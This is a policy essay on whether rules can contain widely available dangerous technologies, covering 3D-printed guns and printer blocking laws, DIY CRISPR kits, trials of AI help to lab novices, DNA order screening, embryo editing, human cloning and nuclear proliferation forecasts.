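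Criminals use printed guns too, though the numbers seem small. Dutch police judged that ready-to-use printed guns were in small supply compared with conventional ones, but saw seizures rising, according to *Dutch Police Confirm Increase in 3D Printed Guns*. In Belgium, The Brussels Times' *3D printed weapons* reported only two publicly known cases, a plot against the politician Bart De Wever and a workshop in Leuven that allegedly sold guns to gangs in Marseille. A team led from the University of Lausanne found 186 cases worldwide in media and police reports, according to *Daring AM*. Studies agree that incidents have increased sharply since 2021, according to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology. These counts depend heavily on what journalists and police choose to report, so they may exaggerate the rise and also miss many guns that have not been found.

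Myanmar comes closest to what Wilson had in mind. After the army seized power in February 2021, some resistance groups that had almost no weapons built FGC-9s. The homemade guns helped, but the groups seem to have used them mainly early in the war and generally switched to captured or smuggled factory-made rifles when they could get them.

### Rules on kits and possession

Kits were much easier to regulate than files because they came from companies. In April 2022, ATF adopted a rule under which a kit or unfinished frame counts as a firearm if someone can readily complete it. From that August, commercial sellers had to add serial numbers and run background checks. The Senate Committee on Public Safety notes two gaps: people who may lawfully own guns can still make their own, and the rule doesn't stop an unlicensed person from selling a homemade gun without a background check.

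Kit sellers and gun owners argued that ATF's rule went beyond what a 1968 law allowed. Howe explains in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on "ghost guns"* that the Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on March 26, 2025, but left room for challenges over particular products. By then Polymer80, the best-known kit company, had gone out of business. The rule probably wasn't the only cause, because several cities had also sued the company, and it paid $5 million in 2023 to settle the suit by Los Angeles.

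The national count kept rising after the rule, but more slowly. Recoveries grew by about 86% a year between 2017 and 2021, then by about 20% a year until 2023. This is a weak test of the rule, because 2023 was its first full year, opponents were still fighting it in court, and kits sold earlier were still in circulation.

California's figures look better for regulation. In June 2022 the state made it a crime to knowingly possess a gun without a serial number and required sellers to treat unfinished frames like complete guns. In 2023 it extended its limits on making guns with milling machines to 3D printers. If California's count is comparable to the federal one, recoveries of guns without serial numbers fell in the state between 2021 and 2023 while rising from about 8,000 to about 19,000 in the rest of the country.

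But California's ghost gun recoveries peaked in late 2021 and early 2022, before either the state law or the federal rule took effect. Gun violence surged across the country during the pandemic and then fell. In 2025 the state's recoveries fell by 17%, while gun homicides fell by 19%, so that year's decline could reflect only a drop in gun crime. The different trend in the rest of the country still suggests that California's laws or lawsuits had some effect, unless police elsewhere were catching up in reporting ghost guns. The data can't separate the effect of possession laws from that of the rules on sellers, which began at about the same time.

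### Printers that refuse to print guns

If more people switch from kits to printing, rules on kit sellers will matter less. New York and California have therefore turned to printer manufacturers. On May 27, 2026, New York's governor signed a budget law that will require printers sold in the state to compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject close matches. A panel of experts will set the standards. The requirement starts in 2029, or later if the panel decides it isn't yet feasible. According to Farrar's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, the law also makes it a felony to distribute gun-printing code without firearms licences.

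California's bill began with fixed deadlines and a criminal penalty for disabling the blocking software in order to make guns. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 26, 2026 is much weaker. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether the standards organisation ASTM International has published a standard for blocking software. If it has, the department gets two years to issue guidance or regulations. The department can stop checking if there is no standard by July 2029.

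Stevenson (2026), in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, thought ASTM was very unlikely to produce a standard, which would leave the law with no effect. In June, legislative staff had heard that ASTM expected to publish a standard in mid-2028. Even on that schedule, California might not have its own rules until 2030.

Opponents think the software will miss guns and block harmless objects. A user could alter a design, change the printer's software or build a printer from common components. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Lieb that a pipe or an S-shaped wall hook might look like a gun part. Mir and other critics also say that the comparison would have to run on a company's servers, so manufacturers could see everything their customers print and governments could later add other objects to the banned list. Decker said "it's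 not going to work", although his trade association supports the laws.

Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, replied that searching by geometry is mature and ready for this use. Physna would benefit from such a requirement. Matching a known part is also easier than recognising one that someone has changed to avoid a match. Photocopiers that refuse to copy banknotes are an encouraging precedent, but they rely on a pattern designed for machines to recognise.

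False alarms may be a bigger problem than the critics' examples suggest, because so few print jobs involve guns. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 10 million jobs are gun parts, and that the software catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else. It would block 95 gun parts and about 10,000 other jobs, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked jobs would be a gun part. Most blocked jobs would still be false alarms unless the software were extraordinarily accurate or gun printing were much more common.

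Supporters' best reply to the critics is that most would-be gun makers are likely to give up if their printer blocks the design. Farrar notes that laws have changed behaviour before by removing easy choices. China's internet filters work in much this way, but most people there had little interest in what the filters blocked. Someone who has bought a printer and looked up a gun design has already made some effort, and so may be harder to deter. Like copy protection on films, the blocking software could also be defeated for everyone by one skilled person, who could publish an altered file that passes the check until the library is updated.

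Manufacturers might still install blocking software in every printer they sell if New York and California require it, since making two versions of a printer costs more than making one. American software companies sold weak encryption worldwide in the 1990s for the same reason. But this would not affect the millions of printers already in use.

### Where guns are scarce and where they are plentiful

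The access claim was true of the files within a week. It was less true of reliable guns in 2013, but kits and hybrid designs have since made it much closer to true for anyone patient enough to learn. Wilson's effect claim, that downloadable guns would make gun control pointless, has been much less accurate. England and Wales banned nearly all handguns in the late 1990s and have had roughly 20 to 40 gun homicides a year since the Liberator appeared, with no upward trend. The United States, which has five to six times as many people, had nearly 18,000 in 2023.

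Americans have hundreds of millions of factory-made guns, so a printed one mainly appeals to someone who can't pass a background check or doesn't want the police to trace it. Even those people often have easier options. Of the guns that California's police recovered and traced in 2025, 42% had come from dealers in other states. A homemade gun makes a bigger difference to what a determined person can do in Europe than in the United States, but the European laws that make guns scarce also restrict the metal parts and ammunition it needs. That helps explain why known cases in Europe number in the dozens or hundreds, although anyone can download the files.

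The low numbers are less reassuring for assassinations, where one working gun may be enough. Police say the man who killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in New York in 2024 probably used a printed gun. In 2022 a man in Japan, which has some of the strictest gun laws in the world, shot the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he had built without a printer.

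## CRISPR kits: the premise that the skill is becoming common

Between 2015 and 2018, gene editing looked like a clear example of a specialist skill becoming common, because kits for using CRISPR, a method only a few years old, went on sale by mail order.

CRISPR, which Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues turned into an editing tool in 2012, uses an enzyme, usually Cas9, to cut DNA. A short strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, guides the enzyme to a matching sequence. When the cell repairs the cut, it often makes a mistake that disables the gene, or it copies in a replacement the experimenter supplied. Each new target requires only a new guide, which is cheap to order, whereas some earlier tools needed a newly designed protein.

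### What a kit can do

The best-known kits came from The Odin, a company in Oakland, California, run by Josiah Zayner, a former NASA researcher. A kit cost less than $200 and contained bacteria, DNA, growth plates and some simple tools. A beginner can use it to change one gene in a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, so that the bacteria grow on a plate that would otherwise kill them. MIT Technology Review's *Biohackers Disregard FDA Warning on DIY Gene Therapy* (2017) pointed out that the kit can't alter human DNA.

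The kit experiment is easy partly because it works even when the edit fails in nearly every cell. The kit provides an enormous number of bacteria, the plate kills those without the edit, and the few survivors multiply until the beginner can see them. Nobody can do this kind of selection inside a person. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and DNA injected into an arm muscle reaches very few of them. Casgevy, the first CRISPR treatment regulators approved, avoids the problem by taking blood stem cells out of the patient, editing them in a specialised facility and putting them back, at a US list price of $2.2 million. So finishing a kit teaches someone very little about what it would take to edit a human.

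### The predictions of 2015 to 2018

Zayner began raising money for the kits online in late 2015. In February 2016 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, listed genome editing among the threats from weapons of mass destruction, because it was cheap, widely available and developing fast. During a talk at a biotechnology conference in October 2017, Zayner injected CRISPR material aimed at a gene that limits muscle growth. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British genetics charity, Zayner also marketed a kit aimed at a human muscle gene, but later withdrew it.

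That same month, Tristan Roberts, a 27-year-old software engineer with HIV, injected himself live on Facebook with an untested gene therapy that three friends had designed. "You can't stop it, you can't regulate these things," he told Gizmodo. Neither injection had any known benefit. Zayner later regretted the stunt, and in February 2018 told *The Atlantic* that somebody was certain to get hurt eventually.

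Roberts was right about access, since no agency can prevent an adult from using a syringe at home. But he also made the much larger claim that regulation was impossible. Zayner predicted injuries but gave no deadline. Clapper said only that misuse might have serious consequences, which nothing that has happened since could disprove.

### Three official responses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replied to the videos in November 2017 with a notice about sellers, *Information About Self-Administration of Gene Therapy*. It states that any use of CRISPR in humans counts as gene therapy, and that selling gene therapies for self-administration, or kits to make them, is illegal. Stanford Law School's *Decoding FDA’s Statement on DIY Gene Therapies* explains that the agency had treated such products as drugs since 1986, and that a company probably couldn't escape the rules by giving them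 away. The Odin and another company, Ascendance Biomedical, told MIT Technology Review that they would keep offering DNA-altering materials. The Odin faced fairly little legal risk in doing so, because its main kit edited bacteria.

In July 2019, California's governor signed what its sponsor called the first US law to regulate CRISPR directly. The law requires anyone selling a gene therapy kit in the state to say on the website and the package that it is not for self-administration (LegiScan, *CA SB180*). Regalado, in *Don’t change your DNA at home, says America’s first CRISPR law*, doubted that any such kit existed. Zayner, who claimed to be the reason for the bill according to Futurism's *New Law Requires “Not for Humans” Label Added to DIY CRISPR Kits*, compared it to a sticker telling people not to ride skateboards on the freeway. Since federal law already prohibited the sale of home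 gene therapies, the label probably changed very little.

Germany regulates where people can do genetic engineering, allowing it only in licensed laboratories. In January 2017, the federal consumer protection office warned that anyone who used such a kit at home risked a fine of up to €50,000. That March, Bavarian officials reported that kits from The Odin contained bacteria that could cause disease, some of them resistant to several antibiotics. Germany then stopped imports of the kit, though the European Union's disease agency thought the risk to healthy users was low. The contamination remains one of the few documented hazards from the kits, and it resulted from poor quality control rather than gene editing.

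### Why so few people got hurt

Very little harm has been publicly recorded since then. There seems to be no confirmed case of a serious injury from home gene editing, or of an attack by someone who learned from a kit. Aaron Traywick, who ran Ascendance Biomedical, injected himself with an untested herpes treatment on stage in February 2018 and died that April, but he drowned in a flotation tank after taking ketamine. Enforcement has also been light. California officials investigated Zayner in 2019 over complaints of practising medicine without a licence, but brought no charges.

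This record could be very incomplete. Nobody keeps a register of home experiments, a person with an infected arm may not tell the doctor how it happened, and a cancer caused by an off-target edit could take years to appear.

Even so, rules can't explain most of the low count. American hobbyists could buy the kits legally and German ones risked a fine for using them, yet neither country has had a known run of injuries. The FDA's notice may have discouraged companies from selling products for use in humans, a small market that mostly disappeared. The difficulty of gene editing probably mattered more. If Zayner's muscles had visibly grown, many more people would have wanted to try, which would have really tested the rules. Home gene editing is therefore poor evidence about whether regulation works.

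### Tacit knowledge

Two American researchers used tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up only by doing, to explain why biological weapons have been harder to make than governments expected. One of them, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, drew on interviews with former weapons scientists in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). When the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant, the staff had written instructions and experienced colleagues from the old plant, but still needed years to make the process work. She also emphasised organisation, because secrecy and rivalry stop people from sharing what they know.

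Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012), studied how scientists in New York made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002. Many commentators took the experiment as proof that anyone could now do the same. Vogel found that it depended on know-how that the laboratory's members had built up over many years and passed on in person.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to run a whole procedure in weeks to months, but that diagnosing a failure nobody has documented takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the easier skills, so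 a novice could do harm without becoming an expert.

The evidence cited for the premise that the skill is becoming common includes the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the roughly 7,500 students who enter an annual genetic engineering competition. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but nearly all of them had teachers, equipment and colleagues. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel wrote about people who lacked some of these, or had them and struggled anyway. The distinction between easy and hard skills is still useful because it replaces a vague argument about tacit knowledge with the question of how far a beginner can get without help.

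### Trials of AI help

AI models make this question somewhat urgent because they might do the teacher's job. By early 2025, several models had beaten most human experts on a test of 322 questions about laboratory work, written with 57 virologists and described in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. But a good answer helps only someone who knows what to ask and can do the laboratory work it describes.

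Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory a task fairly close to what a kit involves (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). They had to put a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Five had an AI model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, and the published totals after two attempts don't add up, so the study is best treated as a pilot for a larger trial.

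*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in an equipped laboratory near Boston for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, and blocked AI tools for the rest. The tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

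| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial task, first attempt (Romero-Severson and colleagues) | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Growing human cells (Hong and colleagues) | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 |
| All three core tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 |

AI made no detectable difference to how many people finished the core tasks, but it did seem to help them get further. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

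The results partly support each side of the argument over tacit knowledge. Among the novices without AI, more than half learned to keep human cells alive, a skill that people supposedly pick up from a mentor, but only about 7% completed all three core tasks.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few people finished. Its designers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. A co-author of the trial wrote for METR that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold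 improvement from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

Much of the novices' trouble came before their hands-on skill was tested. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 then used a plan that could have worked. The others often went wrong because the AI had given them bad advice. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded (41%), whereas the original coding had implied a success rate of 12 out of 56 (about 21%).

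The 41% probably overstates the novices' practical ability, since those who ended up with a workable plan may have been the more capable ones. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Better models can fix bad advice much more readily than clumsy lab work, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a novice could do with AI now.

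AI already helps non-experts substantially with written laboratory plans. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those using only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. The institute also says that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but gives no figures. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a similar result for work on a computer, where novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. It adds that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

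Companies have started using small planning trials to help decide whether to release a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared plans that novices wrote with the company's own model and with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concluded that neither materially helped. Comparing two models can't by itself show how the same people would have done without either. The trial was also small, had one extreme result, and involved no laboratory work, though Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

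### Screening DNA orders

Even a skilled person needs materials. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which could therefore block dangerous orders. Since 2009 many of the largest have belonged to a consortium whose members agree to compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and to check who the customer is. Membership is voluntary, and a company that skips the checks saves money. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system by placing orders that suppliers should have stopped, and reported in 2024 that nearly all of the several dozen suppliers they tried had sent the DNA. The test exposed large gaps in screening, but it did not show that an ordinary buyer could have made anything dangerous from the delivery.

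On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone with federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters with software that a federal agency has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Desktop machines that make DNA must refuse any job that the screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

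Reporting may matter as much as refusal. Suppose each supplier has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order, independently of the others. A buyer who could try ten suppliers without being reported would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting at least one delivery. If suppliers reported every refusal to the authorities, the buyer would have a 90% chance of being reported on the first order. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, because a disguise that fools one supplier will often fool others that use the same software.

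The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, who presumably include most of the people a biosecurity official would worry about. The United States had a similar gap fifty years ago. After scientists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms, the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for the researchers it funded. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Cambridge, Massachusetts, spent months on public hearings and in 1977 passed its own ordinance, which covered all such research in the city and set stricter rules than the federal ones. The work used benchtop equipment in ordinary buildings, much as it does now. Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry despite the stricter rules.

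Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Major American suppliers have endorsed similar legislation because they already pay for screening and want their competitors to pay too. Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks but doesn't require suppliers to screen, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed legal duties for suppliers as part of a wider biotechnology law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards anyway to keep selling to American customers.

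Screening still needs to improve a lot. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the funder Sentinel Bio, hope that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want buyers to remain too unsure of suppliers' practices to know which supplier to approach.

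### He Jiankui and edited embryos

Embryo editing is a better test of whether rules matter once skill is common. An early embryo has only one or a few cells, so there is no need to reach trillions of them, and the embryo's descendants can inherit the change. Fertility clinics worldwide already inject single sperm into eggs, and an embryologist can add CRISPR material in much the same way.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned the work almost unanimously. It offered the girls little benefit, since doctors can prevent a father from passing on HIV in much simpler ways, and the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy. A Chinese court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally.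 In December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The case also revealed that a third edited child had been born.

Other governments had prohibited implanting edited embryos before He Jiankui did it, and China then made its rules much stricter. Since 2021, doing so has been a crime there in serious cases. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that expressly allowed them. Congress has barred the FDA since 2015 from considering applications for trials that would involve such pregnancies. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to do the same as He Jiankui, the Russian health ministry called it premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

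Eight years later, He's three cases are still the only confirmed births from edited embryos. Thousands of embryologists could attempt the procedure, so lack of skill can't explain this. Weak demand explains some of it, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. The edits can also damage chromosomes, which would deter many doctors even without a law. Still, the procedure needs a clinic, trained staff and a patient who will carry the pregnancy, and all of them risk a great deal if it is illegal. A hobbyist with a syringe risks far less and is much harder to find.

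Investors have begun to test the prohibition. By late 2025 at least three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, were proposing to develop embryo editing to prevent disease or, in Bootstrap's case, possibly to enhance children. That May, three professional and industry groups in cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year international moratorium. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would first study whether the procedure could be made safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had looked at countries where it might work legally, including the United Arab Emirates. If one of them allows the procedure, American law may not stop parents from travelling there for it.

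## Human cloning and nuclear weapons: the premise that someone will do it anyway

The premise that someone will do it anyway is true only if at least one person or government is both willing and able to do it. People who use the premise tend to establish either willingness or ability and assume the other. They pointed to scientists who wanted to clone a person in the debate over human cloning, and to countries that could build a bomb in the debate over nuclear weapons. Those scientists and countries did exist, yet there is still no confirmed human clone, and only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons.

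### Human cloning in *Wired*

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. They had removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with the adult cell, and put the embryo into a surrogate mother. Within weeks, President Clinton barred the use of federal money to clone humans, and other governments took similar steps.

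Karpf found that between 1997 and 2002 *Wired* regularly told its readers that human cloning was coming and that they should get used to it. In June 1997, Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in the magazine that fear of clones was a form of racism. The March 1998 cover showed a blond child who was supposedly a clone born in 1999. The story inside was fiction about University of Pennsylvania biologists who ignored Clinton's moratorium and kept the child secret for years.

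By February 2001, the magazine was presenting the prediction as journalism, with a cover that promised a human clone within twelve months. The writer, Brian Alexander, had followed several people who said they were close to cloning a human, and he argued that demand would probably lead to supply. Michael Bishop, president of the animal-cloning company Infigen, told him that somebody was already cloning humans because it was "too bloody easy".

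In December 2002, after her own two-year forecast had expired, Brigitte Boisselier announced that her company, Clonaid, had produced a cloned girl. Clonaid never let independent scientists test the child.

### Why nobody cloned a person

Karpf thinks the story about the Pennsylvania biologists shows why the forecasts failed. Real biologists would have had to lie to the board that reviews research on people, falsify their annual reports and trust every colleague to stay quiet. If anyone talked, the university would fire the whole team, and the junior researchers would never find another job. The experiment would probably fail anyway, since cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts.

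The Roslin team fused 277 eggs with donor cells to produce Dolly the sheep. Only 29 became embryos fit to implant, and one of those became a lamb. At the same success rate, someone cloning a human would need eggs from more than 20 women, if each gave a dozen, as well as several surrogate mothers. The low success rate therefore made the penalties for human cloning more of a deterrent, because more people would have to take part and any of them could report it.

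Karpf also argues that private investors rarely pay for basic research, so there are few breakthroughs without public money. This argument is less convincing for cloning, because Clonaid said in 2000 that it had received a large donation to clone a child.

The legal bans had large gaps. Many countries outlawed the cloning of babies, but the US Congress did not, because the Senate never passed the bans the House approved in 2001 and 2003. The United Nations gave up on a treaty after four years of debate and adopted a nonbinding declaration in 2005. People like Seed and Boisselier were openly willing to try, and they could have found somewhere to work legally. The most likely reason they didn't produce a clone is that they didn't know how.

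Technical difficulty explains the absence of cloned humans less well now than it once did. In 2013, a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. (Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist, had claimed to do this in 2004 but fabricated much of the data.) In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the birth of two healthy macaques, the first primates cloned by Dolly's method. Both were cloned from fetal cells, after the team implanted embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, 42 surrogates produced two babies, and both soon died. In 2024, another Chinese team reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years, but it too came from a fetal cell, and the scientists had to give the embryo placenta-forming cells from a non-cloned embryo.

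The need for fetal cells matters because the customers *Wired* described, such as a rich father grieving for his son, wanted a copy of someone who had already lived. Even a successful clone would disappoint many of them, since it would be a much younger twin with a different upbringing. Infertile couples can usually use ordinary fertility treatment or donors instead. Some people pay about $50,000 to clone a dead pet, but failed pregnancies and sick newborns are a much greater obstacle in human cloning.

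It is hard to say how much the prohibitions contributed. He Jiankui edited human embryos despite rules against it, using a procedure far easier than cloning. If cloning had been as easy, somebody would probably have tried it by now. The cloning record is therefore good evidence against the claim that someone will always do it, but weak evidence that bans work.

### Kennedy's warning

In *The President's News Conference*, a reporter asked Kennedy (1963) whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy said he was continuing the talks because he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons.

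By the end of 1975, there were seven nuclear powers at most. China had joined the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France in 1964. Israel had probably built its first weapons a few years later, though it has never confirmed this, and India had tested a device in 1974 that it described as peaceful. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts ten nuclear states ever, although dozens of countries have been able to make or acquire the weapons. The other three are Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs around 1990. (The count leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up.)

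Five countries got the bomb in the first 19 years of the nuclear age, and five more got it in the following 42. The spread slowed even as the physics became better known and more countries acquired the industry to build a bomb, though most forecasters had expected the opposite.

### Which forecasts were wrong

Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) is the most thorough review of these forecasts, covering six decades of declassified American intelligence and English-language scholarship. The table gives some of its examples, along with Kennedy's warning.

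| Forecast, with the year it was made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet test (1948) | Most likely mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| First Chinese test (1957) | After 1967 | 1964 |
| First Indian test (1966) | 1967 | 1974 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 (1957) | Up to 500 | 4 |
| Nuclear states by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963) | 15 or 20 | 7 at most |

Forecasts of when a particular country would first test a bomb were sometimes too early and sometimes too late, but forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb were nearly always too high. Every country that built one had been on someone's list of suspects beforehand. But if every country that forecasters ever ranked as a top suspect had built one, there would be at least 19 nuclear powers. The most obvious false alarms were Sweden, Japan and West Germany.

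Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters confused the ability to build a bomb with the wish to have one. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" once it was physically able to make atomic weapons. If a 1962 estimate was right, Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had chosen not to. Also in 1960, the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of technology and industry to identify 12 countries that could produce a few weapons within five years. Of those 12, only France, China and India ever built any.

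Kennedy had better information than he gave the reporters. A month earlier his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a list of eight countries that might get the bomb within about a decade. Four of them eventually did (China, India, Israel and South Africa), but only China and Israel did so within that period. McNamara had also rated China's motivation to get the bomb as high, Israel's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and the other five countries' as low or unclear. Kennedy left these ratings out, which Yusuf thinks made outside experts more alarmed.

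Sudden events also made forecasts of nuclear proliferation more pessimistic. In 1966, American intelligence thought that only India was in a position to build a bomb in the next several years. In 1975, a year after India's test, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build one. Of those, only Pakistan and South Africa did. Academics were generally gloomier than the intelligence agencies, and few of them explained how they reached their numbers. The British writer Leonard Beaton, who had been fairly optimistic in 1962, suggested after China's test that there could be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995.

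### The monopoly that lasted four years

Before 1949, American officials made the opposite mistake. President Harry Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American bomb, according to War on the Rocks. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy, but they took less than four.

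Groves knew more about building a bomb than almost anyone, which seems to have made his forecast worse. The historian Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves knew a secret Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Groves also doubted that the ruined Soviet economy could support the necessary industry. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who had seen fewer of the secrets but thought well of Soviet scientists, estimated in 1946 that the Soviets would need five years to build a bomb.

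CIA analysts also believed that the Soviets were short of uranium, even when evidence contradicted it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in early 1947 an informant said a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was shipping out 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of this purity had no use outside a nuclear programme, and the quantity implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts relied on geological figures that showed too little ore for this, so they concluded that the programme was going badly. Five days before the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

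Controlling the uranium did work to some extent. Gordin lists the shortage among the things that most slowed the Soviet project. But officials wrongly expected a very long delay because they had not considered how much Stalin would make the country sacrifice. The false alarms of the 1960s had the same cause. In both cases, forecasters measured ore, factories and engineers but paid too little attention to how badly a government wanted the bomb, which in the 1960s led them to overestimate Sweden's determination.

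### Why so few countries built the bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a bomb needs roughly 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope used in bombs, so a country needs either a plant to concentrate it, or a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel. These are expensive and fairly hard to hide, and each new bomb needs more material, whereas a song can be copied for free. But scarcity can't explain why countries such as Japan, which has the plants and several tons of plutonium, have no bomb.

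The United States had promised to defend Japan and West Germany. A 1960 intelligence estimate predicted that allies would do without their own nuclear weapons for as long as they believed that promise, and Yusuf considers such guarantees one of the most important influences on the pace of proliferation. The promise also gave the United States leverage. South Korea and Taiwan both started weapons programmes and stopped in the 1970s under American pressure, though Taiwan resumed in secret and the United States had to stop it again in 1988.

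Neutral Sweden had no such promise. It did research on a nuclear weapon for years, although Yusuf writes that the European countries that did without the bomb never began a weapons programme. Sweden gave up its effort in the 1960s, when the bomb had become unpopular at home and was competing with conventional forces for money.

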